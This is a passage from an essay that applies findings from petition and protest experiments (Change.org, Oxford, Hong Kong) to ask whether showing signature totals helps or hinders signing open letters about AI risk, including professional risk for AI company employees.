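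The temptation to leave the work to others should be weaker for a letter than for a march. A marcher in Hong Kong gave up part of a hot summer day, while signing a letter takes about a minute. Even if one more name hardly matters, someone who agrees with a letter and has already opened its page saves very little effort by not signing.

Fear of a crackdown applies even less well to open letters. A longer list of signatories does not make signing more dangerous, and it probably makes signing safer for anyone worried about standing out. If this fear was an important reason for the Hong Kong result, the effect on a letter could well be the opposite.

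The wish to show commitment is more relevant, because a rising total makes signing less attractive to people who sign in order to be seen. Anyone who looks can see the first few hundred signatories of an AI letter, but hardly anyone will notice the 100,001st. One signer of the superintelligence statement was proud to be among the first 1,000. Most members of the public probably don't hope to be noticed in this way, and they can tell their friends that they signed however long the list is.

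A signature total also differs from what the students were told, because it counts people who have already acted. The students heard about plans, and although 17 per cent were inclined to go to the march, only 3 per cent did. A march takes place once, so anyone who wants to take part has to estimate beforehand how many others will come. Visitors to a letter can wait and return when the total is higher, though many will forget.

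For these reasons, we can infer little from the German and Hong Kong estimates about how strongly a letter's total might discourage people from signing. They do show that even people who sympathise with a cause sometimes respond to numbers by holding back.

### Names, friends, news and jobs

None of these experiments tested the effect of showing a number beside famous names. On Change.org, the starting signatures came from students and academics whom most visitors would not have known. At Oxford, the researchers showed every petition in the same plain format so that a website's reputation could not influence people. A visitor to the superintelligence statement can see both Geoffrey Hinton's name and the total. If Hinton's support already shows that the worry is serious, the total may add nothing. But if the names make the statement look like a project for celebrities, a large total could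 reassure ordinary people that it is for them too.

The petition experiments also did not show visitors whether their friends had signed. According to van de Rijt and colleagues, seeing the signatures of people they knew would very likely have made the effect stronger. In the Hong Kong experiment, the researchers assumed that students already knew whether their close friends would march, so students learned only about everyone else from the figure of 17 per cent. The figure had a larger effect on students who expected a close friend to go, probably because more of them were undecided.

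People who act together can also influence one another for longer than a web page influences its readers. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) used indirect payments to get some Hong Kong students to attend a protest. Those students were more likely to attend another one a year later, although their political views had not changed. The researchers also varied the share of students they encouraged within each subject and year group, to find out whether classmates affected one another. People who sign a form alone at home have no such contact unless they tell others about it.

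A high total could attract signers through news coverage, an effect the experiments deliberately excluded. Starting a petition with 59 signatures instead of five won't get it into a newspaper. When an AI letter passes 50,000, a journalist may mention it, and readers may then visit the page and sign, even if they pay no attention to the total shown there. Van de Rijt and colleagues accept that several such effects together could be much stronger than the one they measured.

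These experiments also did not test professional risk. The Oxford participants gave their names to a university study that kept them anonymous, and no employer would learn what they had chosen. The Hong Kong students risked arrest, but that danger came from the authorities and seemed to grow with the crowd. An engineer at an AI company has to consider how managers and colleagues might react, so a test of that risk would have to show employees how many people at their own company had already signed.
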